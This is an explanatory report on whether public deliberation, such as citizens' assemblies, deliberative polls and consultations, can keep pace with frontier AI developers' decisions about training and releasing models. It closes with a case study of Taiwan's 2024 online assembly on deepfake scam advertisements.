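# Timescales of Frontier AI Decisions and of Public Deliberation

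## How to compare the speed of AI decisions with the speed of public deliberation

In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of a new model before opening it to wide use by its own staff, according to the model's safety report, *System Card* (2026). Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population, take months. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's 2020 chapter for the OECD, reports an average of 47 weeks between the first and last meetings of six assemblies.

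The 24 hours and the 47 weeks measure different things. The 24 hours are the length of a review that Anthropic arranged because early signs in training had pointed to a very capable model, so the company knew a decision was coming before the review began. The 47 weeks leave out the time organisers spent setting up each assembly. To tell whether the public could have had a say in a particular decision, one has to know when the company first saw it coming, when anyone outside the company found out, and how long a deliberative process takes, including setup.

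### From training run to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It begins with a training run, one continuous effort to train a model on a large computing cluster. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data. At Anthropic, this data includes public web pages, licensed or private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results.

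Developers save snapshots of a model during training and test them. Anthropic bases its final risk assessment both on the versions it might release and on the trend across earlier ones. Evidence about a model therefore arrives gradually, as does the awareness that someone will have to decide what to do with it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it. During internal deployment, the company uses the model itself, before or without releasing it to the public. It tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and monitors what it does. External deployment gives customers access to the model, which adds the risk of misuse at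 scale.

Internal deployment carries risks of its own. Anthropic held its 24-hour review to get assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Release can be partial, as a developer may give a model only to a few partner organisations. Outside testers, some of them government bodies, often get access before release, and since November 2026 a few have worked inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

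A company's leaders decide when to start and stop a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a self-imposed pause in training. For deployments, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, review the evidence and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on a model, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the model changes the company's assessment of risk.

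### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares these policies across the industry. It lists features they share, including conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy.

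Such a framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI defines two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 statement about a model called Astra, describes a model at the Critical level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

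To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. The company sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed it. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as trials with human experts. The group also considers how much it trusts the tests, so the scores alone do not settle the decision. OpenAI's framework includes a fast track for urgent risks but gives no number of days for any of these steps, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how long a decision takes.

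A safety framework is a collection of standing rules, which are fixed in advance and govern many later decisions. Some are conditional commitments, which have the form "if we observe this, we will do that". Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI described another conditional commitment in August 2026. When its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

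No assembly could deliberate on such an alarm, but members of the public could spend months on the rule that governs it. A slow process may therefore be able to shape a fast decision by settling a standing rule beforehand. However, the developers write these rules and can change them. Anthropic (2026) put four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the last with a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Legislation also covers some of the same matters. OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit a Californian transparency law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

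### What deliberation adds to a poll or a vote

An opinion poll records what people think when asked, even if they have never considered the question. A vote counts choices between options that someone else has drafted. Both can be quick, and both may be enough on a familiar subject. But few people have a settled view on whether a developer should keep training a model that has reached a Critical threshold, and most would need to learn what the threshold is before they could form one.

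In a deliberative process, members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it and give a considered judgment. The citizens' assembly is the most elaborate kind. Organisers often post invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population, then draw from those who accept a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age. Experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue present to the members and answer their questions. Members can ask for more evidence or other speakers, which Česnulaitytė gives as one reason the meetings are spread over many weeks. Trained facilitators then lead the members' discussion. At the end, the members vote on recommendations, often with a minority report for views that did not prevail.

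A deliberative poll requires less of its participants than an assembly. Researchers survey a random sample, hold a short period of briefing and small-group discussion, and survey the participants again. The poll measures how their opinions changed but, unlike an assembly, doesn't produce detailed proposals.

Two other kinds are looser. A public consultation is an open call for comments on a proposal, with a fixed closing date and self-selected respondents. A participatory platform is a website, such as Polis, where many people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Neither guarantees that participants learn about the issue before giving their views. Someone who answers a consultation may never see an opposing argument, and a platform's users may be quite unlike the general population. Having time for a consultation before a decision is therefore weaker evidence of a chance for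 public deliberation than having time for an assembly.

### Three measures and a test

Three lengths of time make the comparison possible. The measures are this report's own and not standard terms in either field.

Process time is the time from the decision to convene a deliberative process to its recommendations. Durations measured from first meeting to last, like the 47 weeks above, are shorter because they leave out the time spent finding money, recruiting members and preparing evidence.

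The decision window starts when the deciders know that a decision is coming and ends when they make it or when it becomes hard to undo, whichever comes first. The second condition covers decisions that are effectively made before their official date. For example, a company that has signed the construction contracts for a data centre has in practice decided to build it, even if the final approval comes months later.

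The public window is the part of the decision window that remains once outsiders know the decision is coming. It is zero when a company announces a decision only after making it. Giving a model to an outside tester who must keep it confidential does not start the public window, because the people who might convene an assembly still don't know about the decision.

Write *P* for process time, *D* for the decision window and *W* for the public window, so that *W* ≤ *D*. The test then has three possible results:

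- If *P* > *D*, speed is the obstacle. The process would have finished too late even if the company had told everyone on the first day.
- If *W* < *P* ≤ *D*, secrecy is the obstacle. There was enough time, but the public learned of the decision when too little of it was left.
- If *P* ≤ *W*, the decision is within reach in time.

Suppose that an invented developer faces three decisions, and that the process on offer takes 20 weeks.

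| Decision (invented) | Decision window | Public window | Result for a 20-week process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let all staff use a new model | 3 weeks | none | Speed is the obstacle |
| Release a model to the public | 30 weeks | 2 weeks | Secrecy is the obstacle |
| Rewrite the safety framework | 40 weeks | 26 weeks | Within reach |

Even with full openness about the staff's use of the model, the process would have ended 17 weeks late. The company spent 30 weeks planning the release but mentioned it only in the last two, so the recommendations would arrive 18 weeks after the model. Announcing the release by the tenth week of planning would have left just enough time. For the safety framework, the process would finish with six weeks to spare.

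If the process took two weeks instead of 20, it could be completed in time for the release, with no days to spare. For the staff's use of the model, the obstacle would change from speed to secrecy, because the process would fit within the three-week decision window but the public window would still be zero. The test's result therefore always applies to a decision and a particular process, and the claim that a decision is "too fast for the public" is incomplete unless it names the process.

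### The limits of the test

The start of the decision window is the hardest date to find, because the window opens inside a company and developers rarely disclose when they began to consider a decision. The public window is usually measurable because announcements and releases have public dates. OpenAI commits to keeping internal records of the reports to its Safety Advisory Group and of the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For major deployments, it also promises to give the public an account of its tests and reasons, with redactions where it considers them necessary. These commitments do not include the date on which the question first came up.

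Even an insider might struggle to name that date. Under OpenAI's framework, the company starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. One could count from that forecast, from the first worrying test result or from the report to the advisory group, and these dates might be months apart.

Outside evidence can still set bounds on the length of the decision window. A dated document in which a company discusses a coming decision gives a minimum. If public deliberation would have taken no longer than that minimum, speed was not the obstacle. An unforeseen event, such as an accident, gives a maximum, because nobody can start weighing a response until the event happens. If deliberation would have taken longer than that maximum, speed was the obstacle. If it would have taken a length of time between the two bounds, the evidence cannot settle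 whether speed was the obstacle. It will often be possible to show that the public could not have deliberated in time, but not whether speed or secrecy was the reason.

The test is also somewhat biased toward deliberation, because it assumes that someone with money and a clear question convenes the process on the day the news comes out. Each week of delay in convening it uses up part of the public window, so "within reach" describes the best case.

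Finishing deliberation before a decision does not give the public any power over the outcome. Public authorities commissioned the assemblies in the OECD's data and respond to their recommendations. A private developer does neither unless it chooses to commission an assembly. OpenAI's framework provides for outside participation by evaluators, testers of safeguards and experts in particular risks, but leaves the final decision with the chief executive, subject to the board. Under those rules, the chief executive and the board would be free to ignore an assembly's recommendations even if it finished its work ten weeks before a release.

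## How long citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and consultations take

The best evidence on process time comes from 289 deliberative processes, dating from 1986 to 2019, that the OECD gathered for a 2020 report. Česnulaitytė explains that a public authority commissioned each process, the organisers chose participants by lottery and matched them to the population, and the participants deliberated face to face for at least one full day. The OECD took suggestions on where to look from a network of practitioners, officials and academics, so its averages describe processes those people knew about, not a random sample. The averages also exclude processes shorter than a day.

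### The 130-day sum

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in another chapter of the same report, put the average process at 3.7 full days of meetings spread over 6.6 weeks. Organisers also need time before the first meeting to write briefing material and plan the agenda. Among the 98 cases for which the OECD had figures, this preparation took at least five weeks in 98% and at least 12 weeks in 48%.

Twelve weeks of preparation plus 6.6 weeks of meetings comes to 18.6 weeks, or about 130 days. This assumes the organisers recruit participants while they prepare. Recruitment by the usual two-stage lottery takes three to eight weeks, so if they recruit only after preparing, the total rises to 151–186 days. Organisers who prepare in five weeks, close to the fastest in the data, need about 81 days. None of these totals includes time for an official reply.

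The sum is rough because slightly fewer than half the cases reached 12 weeks, so the median preparation was a little shorter than that. The OECD also knew the preparation time for only a third of its cases, and the others may have been different. An error in the opposite direction arises because the OECD counts from when a coordinating team starts work, whereas process time starts with the decision to convene. An authority may need weeks between the two to find the money and hire the team.

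The average also combines formats that differ greatly. The most common is the citizens' jury, which has about 34 members and is smaller and shorter than an assembly. The table adds five and 12 weeks of preparation to Česnulaitytė's averages for each format.

| Format | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Total with 5 weeks' preparation | Total with 12 weeks' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
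| Deliberative poll | 1.6 | under a week | about 5 weeks | about 12 weeks |
| Citizens' jury | 4.1 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 17 weeks |
| All formats | 3.7 | 6.6 weeks | 11.6 weeks | 18.6 weeks |
| Citizens' assembly | 18.8 | 47 weeks | 52 weeks | 59 weeks |

The last row is based on only six assemblies, all in Canada and Ireland. The name of a process also doesn't reliably indicate its length. Česnulaitytė counts five processes as juries, three in the UK and two in Canada, although their organisers called them citizens' assemblies. Someone who proposes "a citizens' assembly on AI" could mean anything from four to nineteen days of meetings.

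The OECD's more recent count, in *Citizen participation and deliberation*, covers 716 processes in its member countries up to 2023, of which 148 took place from 2021 onwards. According to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*, online meetings were the most common medium for deliberation in 2021, while the 2020 averages describe people who met in person. Online processes may well be quicker to arrange, but the larger count doesn't show whether they are.

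### From mandate to official reply

A process begins with a mandate, in which the commissioning authority sets the question and says what it will do with the answer. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, under which an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it calls for only a yes or no, if someone has already chosen the solution, or if it requires an immediate response. "Should the company release this model?" fails the first test, but "Under what conditions should a company release a model like this?" would pass.

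Next, the organisers hold the lottery, writing to at least 2,000 people in a small town and as many as 30,000 for a national process. Staff can write the briefing material while they wait for replies. The members then hold their meetings, and usually draft and vote on their recommendations in the last of them.

The official reply to recommendations is not counted in process time, but it can take longer than the meetings. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021) describes the deliberative committees of the Brussels parliaments, each made up of 45 residents and 15 members of parliament. One committee considered how to introduce 5G mobile networks. Preparing a committee takes about three months, and its members then meet for at least four full days. Parliament and government have six months to respond to the recommendations in writing.

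### Two assemblies from mandate to law

President Macron announced France's Citizens' Convention for Climate on 25 April 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests. His prime minister issued the mandate on 2 July, asking 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The members first met on 4 October. The pandemic delayed their final session from April to June 2020, and they finished voting on their proposals on 21 June, 355 days after the mandate. Macron replied eight days later. The Climate and Resilience Act, which the OECD says the convention influenced, became law on 22 August 2021.

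Ireland's parliament approved its Citizens' Assembly in July 2016. The members first met on 15 October and turned to abortion at the end of November. They spent five weekends on the subject and voted on 22 and 23 April 2017. Their report reached parliament on 29 June, and a parliamentary committee worked on it until December. The government then called a referendum for 25 May 2018, and voters removed the constitutional ban. The act permitting abortion became law on 20 December 2018.

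| Interval (approximate) | France, climate | Ireland, abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to first meeting | 3 months | 3 months |
| First meeting to vote on recommendations | 8½ months | 6 months |
| Vote on recommendations to law | 14 months | 20 months |
| Mandate to law | 26 months | 29 months |

In both Ireland and France, politicians took longer to act on the recommendations than the citizens had taken to reach them. An AI developer that asked an assembly for advice would have no law to pass and could follow the recommendations the same week, so the relevant figure is the time from mandate to recommendations, which was nine months in Ireland and almost a year in France.

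### Short panels, polls and consultations

Panels on AI have been much shorter than either of these. During its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens on AI that met over three weekends between February and April. The 11 members of the UK's People's Panel on AI followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and presented their recommendations within the week. These durations are counted from the first meeting. With five weeks of preparation, the OECD's practical minimum, a one-week panel would take six weeks.

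Deliberative polls are even quicker once the participants have arrived. For *America in One Room*, researchers at Stanford University and their partners gathered about 500 American voters in Texas from 19 to 22 September 2019. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes an online process that the Chilean Senate organised with Stanford in 2021, in which 514 people discussed pensions and healthcare over three days. Taiwan's 2024 online assembly on deepfake advertisements met for a single day. Meta has also used the deliberative poll format for its forums on AI.

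A public consultation has to stay open long enough for people to notice it and write a reply, though it needs no lottery to select participants. The UK government's consultation on its AI white paper ran for 12 weeks, from 29 March to 21 June 2023. The government published its response on 6 February 2024, seven and a half months after the closing date. The European Commission also normally allows 12 weeks, but it allowed about seven for its consultation on rules for general-purpose AI models, from 30 July to 18 September 2024. A consultation is open for about as long as a fast citizens' jury takes from start to finish.

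Polis exercises last for weeks too. Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran one for about a month in early 2025, and nearly 8,000 residents took part. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national Polis exercise in 2024, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026). Adding participants does not make an exercise longer, because people vote on statements in their own time and organisers don't have to arrange seats or facilitators for them.

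### Mass input in a week

Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question about 81,000 users of its Claude models in a single week. Even a company in a hurry could fit such an exercise into many of its decisions, and the interviews let people explain their views, which a poll with fixed answers doesn't.

The interviews were not deliberative, however, because each of Anthropic's users talked to a machine alone. The exercise was closer to what Chwalisz calls "opinion giving". Because the participants used the product and had chosen to answer, there is no reason to expect them to resemble the general population.

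France tried both kinds of exercise in 2019. Early that year, its Great National Debate gathered 1.9 million submissions through an online platform. The Convention for Climate, which Česnulaitytė calls a sequel to that debate, then gave 150 people most of a year to work out detailed proposals. The government wanted the convention even though it had already held the debate. A developer could likewise find out in a week which uses of AI its customers fear most, but it would need longer to learn what they would accept after hearing the arguments.

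### Consecutive meetings and standing panels

Organisers can cut the most calendar time by holding the meetings back to back. In Česnulaitytė's data, juries that met on consecutive days deliberated for 3.4 days on average and finished within a week. Juries that spread their meetings out deliberated for 4.1 days, less than a day longer, but took seven weeks. Many Canadian and Australian organisers still prefer to spread meetings out because they believe people need the gaps to learn.

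Preparation is harder to shorten, but a standing panel can help. The Toronto Planning Review Panel, which advised the city's planners, needed three months for its lottery and preparation, according to Chwalisz. After four days of training, the same members met for 12 to 16 full days over two years, or roughly once every six to nine weeks. The planners could therefore put a new question to the existing panel within about nine weeks. Chwalisz still advises organisations to choose at least the first year's questions in advance, which suggests that such a panel is better suited to foreseeable questions than to unexpected ones.

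Other standing bodies save less time than one might expect. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a permanent council of 24 citizens that mainly chooses topics. For each topic, the secretariat draws a new panel of 25 to 50 people. Chwalisz gives three months for the lottery, followed by at least three full-day meetings over three months. The council chose the first topic, working conditions in healthcare, in February 2020, and the panel presented its recommendations in October. The second panel first met in early March 2021 and reported in June. Ostbelgien no longer has to repeat the eight months spent designing the system and winning the parties' support. The same work took about a year each in Brussels and Paris.

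Bogotá's times are the shortest in Chwalisz's comparison. Its Itinerant Citizens' Assembly, a series of assemblies that pass their work on to one another, took three to five months to design, then three weeks for the lottery and two weeks for learning and meetings. A city that reused the design could in principle go from invitation to recommendations in 35 days, compared with 130 days for a typical process. The trade-off was a short period of deliberation, with a guaranteed minimum of two full days.

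Standing arrangements remain uncommon, although the OECD's count of them rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023. Most are local or regional.

### AI tools that read the comments

AI tools have so far saved time mainly on reading what the public wrote. In 2024 the city of Cambridge in England consulted residents on a design code, a set of guidelines for building in its northern neighbourhoods. The council used Go Vocal's software to analyse the comments, and the OECD reports that the council's team estimated this halved the time needed for analysis. Go Vocal puts the saving at about ten hours, which is little more than one working day in a process that lasts for weeks.

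*The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (Lord, 2025) reports a trial of PlanAI, a tool for summarising comments on planning documents, by Lord's team at the University of Liverpool and the planning service for Greater Cambridge. A planning officer took 18 hours to summarise 320 submissions from three consultations, and the tool took 16 minutes. The officer's whole job, which included downloading and processing the submissions, took just over 60 hours, so using the tool for the summaries would cut the total by about 30%. Lord, who helped to develop the tool, says an assessment found no discernible difference in quality between the two sets of summaries.

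Five more planning authorities then tried PlanAI. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post by the UK's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), reports efficiency gains of around 90% across them. It also reports that some authorities took two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and run the tool several times. Planners in Greenwich found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies. In Greater Cambridge, about 5% of respondents opted out of having an AI summarise their comments, so officers read those themselves. The UK government's *Hounslow and Chesterfield cut response processing time by 45%* describes a separate pilot that combined automatic tagging with shared templates and a single database.

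All of these savings come after the public has replied, so they don't shorten a 12-week consultation period. The tools could do more to speed up the official response, which took the UK government seven and a half months for its AI white paper. But much of that time was presumably spent deciding what to do, and summarizing the replies faster would not shorten that part.

Organisers have used AI for smaller jobs within deliberation. At the Belgian panel on AI, facilitators recorded the discussions and used software to transcribe them, which the OECD says greatly reduced the time spent on transcripts and summaries. In Chile, an automated facilitator shared out speaking time. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts statements a group might agree on, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The OECD reports that the machine made statements clearer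 and helped groups find consensus. Such a tool might shorten drafting, but people would still need as much time to understand the subject, which is the main purpose of the meetings.

### What a faster process may cost

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for the research institute DemocracyNext, argue that a citizens' assembly both produces recommendations and gives its members practice in skills such as weighing evidence, listening and reaching a judgment together. They argue that these skills weaken without use, so a tool should be judged by whether people can still deliberate as well once it is removed.

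The paper sorts tasks by what participants lose when a machine does them. They lose almost nothing with transcription, translation and scheduling, because people learn little from taking notes. They lose more when a machine writes the first summary of the discussion or filters the questions for the experts, because they could have done that work themselves. That loss may be acceptable if time is short and participants go on to question the result. Having a machine make sense of a discussion or facilitate it destroys what the organisers wanted. Practitioners quoted in the paper said that software puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions when it summarises a group's conversation and presents the result as "what you said".

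Replacing the participants with simulated ones would be faster than any other method described here. Some companies already build artificial populations from data on people's behaviour and use them to predict what the public would think. Chwalisz and colleagues object that a simulated public learns nothing, and that its answer is roughly an average of the opinions people started with, which deliberation is supposed to change. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar questions, including most questions about frontier models.

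How much of this loss happens in practice is uncertain. Chwalisz and colleagues call it a hypothesis that recommendations are more trustworthy and legitimate when the process exercises these skills. They acknowledge that researchers haven't tested most of the tools for their effect on people's abilities. They also worry that where the public already distrusts AI, using it might discredit an otherwise sound assembly. They compare this with electronic voting, which is technically possible but which many people don't trust.

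Demos, a British think tank, has begun collecting evidence through Waves, a €1 million trial of digital deliberation with local councils. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first trial, on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered an opening question online, and a lottery then chose 41 of them for three online sessions. A trained facilitator led the small groups for part of each session, and participants ran the discussion themselves for another part, with software prompting anyone who had not spoken.

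When participants ran the discussion themselves, between 83% and 93% of them, depending on the session, felt able to share their ideas. The observer was less comfortable with this format, and some groups sat in silence at first, although they improved with practice. Several people found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long, and one participant said that two others had "hardly said a word" because they seemed nervous. Some of the discussions were audio only, and several people would have preferred to see each other. Demos concluded that it was still uncertain whether the discussions could do without human facilitators.

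These results concern how easily people could speak. Demos did not report whether participants learned less without a facilitator or whether other residents would trust the outcome, and Chwalisz and colleagues fear losses in both learning and trust. The trial also aimed to involve more people, not to finish sooner. After the three sessions, Demos took the group's ideas back to the wider borough for comment and planned to reconvene the smaller group to reach its conclusions.

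## Taiwan's 2024 online assembly on deepfake advertisements

In early 2024, Taiwanese social media carried many advertisements for fraudulent investments, some using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, has described the government's response in several talks. In Tang's account, a random sample of citizens deliberated online for five hours in March, and a language model combined their ideas into a package that over 85% of them were happy with. The legislature had passed a law by July. That would be four months from deliberation to statute, compared with 14 for the French climate convention and 20 for the Irish assembly. Official records support the July date but differ from Tang's account of what the citizens decided and how much they influenced the law.

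### Seven weeks of preparation for one afternoon

The ministry had relevant experience before the 2024 assembly. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, it joined Alignment Assemblies, a project run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, in May 2023 and held workshops on AI in two cities that August and September. Liu (2024) recounts in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that the ministry's academic partners, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford University, had already run two deliberative polls in Taiwan, on net-zero emissions and on responsible AI.

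The first dated step towards the assembly was a meeting of seven scholars on 6 February 2024 to advise on the reading material. According to the ministry's full report, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers then sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers through the government's official short code and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%. They drew a sample of the respondents that matched the population by gender, age and place of residence, and added people who worked in digital industries.

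Tang recalls that the messages contained the question, "How can we solve this issue together?" But a copy submitted to Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking service, is only an invitation to register for an online assembly on using AI to make information more reliable.

On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met in 44 online rooms (45 according to Tang) of about ten people each. They had a handbook with arguments for and against each policy option, and each of the two sessions opened with a short video. Stanford's software divided speaking time, prompted quiet participants to speak and transcribed the discussion. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts. The participants answered the same survey before and after, so the event was a deliberative poll, although the ministry called it an assembly.

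According to Tang, language models combined the rooms' ideas, which usually takes human facilitators a week, and the participants voted on the result the same day. The ministry's report does not describe a combined package or a vote on one, and Liu's entry lists the decision method as an opinion survey. Several answers in that survey received about 85% support, which may be the source of Tang's figure.

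The assembly took place 46 days after the experts' meeting. The decision to convene it must have come earlier, so the process time was at least 46 days, which is within the five to 12 weeks estimated above for a deliberative poll. If the language models did save a week, the organisers would have needed about 53 days without them. Preparation took up most of the time, and the models did not shorten it.

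The sample was also less representative than Tang suggests. Tang says it matched the population on education, but the ministry doesn't list education among its selection criteria. About 88% of the participants had at least a college degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work. No one from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. Text-message invitations to an online event are quick to send, but they probably favour people who are already comfortable online.

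### From the assembly to the law

The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on 9 May. Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* reported that it would require foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and remove scam advertisements when ordered to. The legislature passed the bill on 12 July (Taipei Times, 2024) and the rest of the anti-fraud package by 16 July (Ministry of Justice, *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章*, 2024). The president promulgated the bill as the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 31 July, and most of it took effect that day (Presidential Office [總統府], 2024).

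| Date | Event | Time from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Financial regulator meets other agencies, Google and Meta about scam advertisements | a year before |
| May 2023 | Ministry joins Alignment Assemblies | 10 months before |
| 6 February 2024 | Scholars advise on the reading material | 46 days before |
| 23 March 2024 | Assembly | – |
| 17 April 2024 | Ministry meets Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 25 days after |
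| 9 May 2024 | Cabinet approves the bill | 47 days after |
| 12 July 2024 | Legislature passes the bill | 111 days after |
| 31 July 2024 | President promulgates the act | 130 days after |
| September 2024 | Ministry presents enforcement rules | 6 months after |
| May 2025 | Platforms submit anti-fraud plans | 14 months after |

According to the records, the legislature passed the law more than three and a half months after the assembly, not "only two months after", as Tang says in another talk. The event closest to the two-month mark was the cabinet's approval of the bill, but that approval had no legal force. Tang's other account, which gives the period as March to July, is correct.

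The platforms' duties took longer to become routine. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) reported in September that platforms would have 24 hours to remove an advertisement after a government notice. Their anti-fraud plans followed in May 2025, and their first transparency reports were due by that December (Taipei Times, 2025).

### What the participants supported and what the act requires

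The assembly's agenda covered much more than fraudulent advertising. Participants discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", help users maintain it and raise standards. The table compares some of the proposals in the survey with the act's rules for advertising platforms.

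| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change, in percentage points | In the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated material | 89.7% | −2.5 | Only for advertisements with AI-generated images of people |
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 | Partly, through plans to detect fraud |
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 | Fines, but for breaching duties on advertising |
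| Suspension of AI systems that violate standards, pending review | 83.5% | −6.9 | No |
| Oversight of fact-checking by an independent citizens' group | 79.4% | −4.3 | No |
| Disclosure of the algorithms that analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 | No |

Deliberation hardly changed participants' support for fines. About 90% favoured them beforehand, so the government would have found the same support in an ordinary poll. Deliberation had more effect on support for disclosing algorithms, which fell from 83% to 56%. Participants endorsed both self-regulation and government supervision, with 85% saying that platforms should bear the main responsibility and 86% saying that the government should.

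The act's central rule requires platforms to verify the identity of whoever places or pays for an advertisement, by digital signature or an equally secure method. None of the survey results in the ministry's report concerns this rule. But four days after the assembly, Tang told visiting students that the participants favoured digital signatures for advertisements and more oversight of large platforms, according to the transcript in SayIt's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* (2024). The idea for the rule may therefore have come from the discussions in the rooms.

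Platforms must also show who placed and paid for each advertisement, and publish an annual transparency report. A platform that knows about a scam advertisement and fails to remove it is liable, together with the advertiser, for victims' losses. In serious cases, a platform that fails to remove advertisements after official notice can be fined up to NT$100 million, about US$3 million. According to Chin, the maximum in the cabinet's bill was NT$25 million, so the legislature raised it.

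The anti-fraud law probably did not originate in the assembly. Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Two weeks before the assembly, Tang was already urging the legislature to amend the Electronic Signature Act to make impersonation harder (Taipei Times, 2024). The anti-fraud law also covers banks, telephone companies and prison sentences, which were not on the assembly's agenda. The ministry's report describes the bill's ban on fraudulent advertisements and its disclosure rule for deepfakes only as in line with what the public expected. The assembly may have strengthened those clauses or made them easier to defend, but the records don't show how the bill would have looked without it.

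### The claimed 94% fall

Tang, citing official sources, says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% throughout 2025. In a statement to Reuters, the ministry said stricter regulation over the past year had reduced scam advertisements involving investments by 96% and those involving impersonation by 94%. Reuters does not give a starting date or counting method for either figure.

Other evidence suggests a real but smaller fall. In Meta's internal tests, also reported by Reuters, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it. According to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025), the government's count of investment fraud cases fell from 186 a day to 90 between December 2024 and March 2025. But the number of scam advertisements that Taiwan's financial regulator flagged on Meta and Google rose by 7.1% in the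 first five months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the journalist 陳 (2025). None of these measures is the same as the ministry's. The regulator's count also depends on how hard officials look, so it can rise while the public sees fewer scams.

Several other measures could account for part of the fall. The ministry built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms, opened a portal where the public could report scams, and formed partnerships with private companies. In late May 2024, before the law passed, it set up a mailbox for public figures to report impersonation. By August, 44 of them were using it and some had noticed an improvement, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024). Because all this happened within about a year, before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of verification from the effects of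 these other measures.

Some of the harm also moved to other countries. Meta's analysts found that when verification kept an advertisement out of Taiwan, the company's system showed it more often to users elsewhere. Scammers have also continued to target Taiwan. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements there since March 2024. That number is hard to reconcile with Tang's description of the problem as "all but solved", even if most of those advertisements reached few people.

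### The conditions for speed, and whether an AI company could meet them

The harm was easy to see, so citizens could discuss it without confidential evidence. Telecommunications and online fraud reached a record of more than 20,000 cases in 2023, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a study by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. The issue had also been public since at least March 2023, 16 months before the legislature voted, which left ample time for a process of about seven weeks. Inside an AI company, the harm from a new model is usually a forecast based on the company's own tests. Participants in a similar assembly would need access to those results, and the company would have to announce the decision at least seven weeks before making it.

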